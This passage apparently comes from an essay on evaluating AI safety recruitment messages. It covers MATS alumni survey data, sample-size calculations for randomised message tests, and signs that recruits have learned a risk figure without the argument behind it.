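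MATS has published more about its alumni, but its claims are inconsistent. On its website, it claims that 80% of all alumni work in the field, but in a message to a language-research mailing list, it claimed this only of those who had graduated before 2025. Low response rates are a bigger problem. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports that 78% of survey respondents were doing alignment work, but only 72 people, or 46% of alumni, responded. The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the other alumni were doing alignment work, to 90%, if all of them were.

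*MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports on both retention and quality. About five months after the programme, 61% of a group of 36 were working full-time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some related work. Three-quarters had published results in some form, and conferences had accepted 57% of those. It's unclear how much of this success came from MATS's training and how much from its selection of applicants. About 2,200 people applied for some 120 places in summer 2026, and many of those chosen would presumably have found safety work anyway. An unsigned analysis of MATS's 2025 alumni survey therefore treats the answers as an upper bound on the fellowship's effect. It would be fairer to compare fellows with applicants who reached the last round and narrowly missed a place.

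The outcomes in the table don't cover people who read a message and decided that the field wasn't for them. A recruiter can ask a random sample of these people why they declined and whether they would read another message. The answers will be incomplete, but it would be useful to learn, for example, that five machine-learning researchers all stopped reading at the same sentence.

### How many people a comparison needs

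To compare two messages, a recruiter should assign them at random and decide beforehand what counts as follow-through, such as finishing a project within six months. The follow-through rate should be a share of everyone who got the message, not just those who replied. Otherwise a message that repels nearly everybody could look better because the few people who replied were keen.

Suppose 15% follow through after the present message, and the recruiter hopes that a new one will raise this to 20%. The usual approximation for the number of people is:

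people per message = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.15 and p₂ is 0.20. The 7.85 comes from two conventions, a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none (the 5% level) and an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (80% power). The bracket is 0.1275 + 0.16, or 0.2875, and the squared difference is 0.0025. The result is 903 people per message, or about 1,800 in all. Larger effects need far fewer people, about 250 per message for a rise from 15% to 25% and about 120 for a rise to 30%.

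80,000 Hours could run such a test. It had 9,444 applications for career advice in 2024, so it could reach 1,800 applicants in about ten weeks. Testing only applicants who went on to a call with an adviser would take about 16 months. A student group that meets 60 newcomers a year would need 30 years. Missing answers increase the number of people needed. If only 46% reply to the follow-up, as in the MATS survey, the recruiter has to send each message to nearly 2,000 people, and those who reply may still differ from those who don't. Counting an outcome that doesn't require a survey, such as submitted projects, avoids much of this problem.

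Testing each message on 100 people doesn't give a small group enough data to say which works better, because it can reliably detect a rise from 15% only if the rate reaches about 31%. The group can instead run a joint test with other groups, or talk to the people it recruited and the people it lost. Counting sign-ups instead of finished projects gives an answer sooner, but a frightening message might bring in more sign-ups and fewer finished projects.

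The message that gets more people to follow through can still produce fewer useful researchers. If 20 of every 100 people follow through after one message and a quarter of them do useful work, the field gains five researchers. If 15 of every 100 follow through after the other and half of them do useful work, it gains seven or eight.

### Signs that a message is failing

Recruits who leave when their p(doom) falls may have misunderstood why they joined. If someone thought the work was worth doing even at 2% but quits when their estimate drops from 30% to 5%, they probably believed they needed a high estimate to belong. Quitting is reasonable, though, if their estimate has fallen below the lowest probability at which they think the work is worthwhile. To tell these cases apart later, the recruiter can ask at the start, "Would you still do this if you thought the risk was half as large?"

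Another bad sign is a recruit who repeats a number but can't say which outcome it covers, by what date, or what would lower it. If everyone in an intake gives the recruiter's own figure, they have learned the figure without the argument. BlueDot Impact promises on its course page that participants will leave with their own opinion on which threats matter. A course leader could check this by asking each participant to write down an estimate and the best objection to it before the group discusses them.

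Some failures show up in what recruits do later. If they are very worried after six months but still have no project, the message frightened them without giving them a first step. Other recruits move into work that has little to do with the danger. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* lists three former fellows who classed their jobs as work on AI capabilities, although one of them also mentioned alignment. A programme that counts every job at an AI company as a success would miss this. If specialists keep declining while enthusiastic beginners accept, the recruiter should show the message to a few of the specialists before sending it again.
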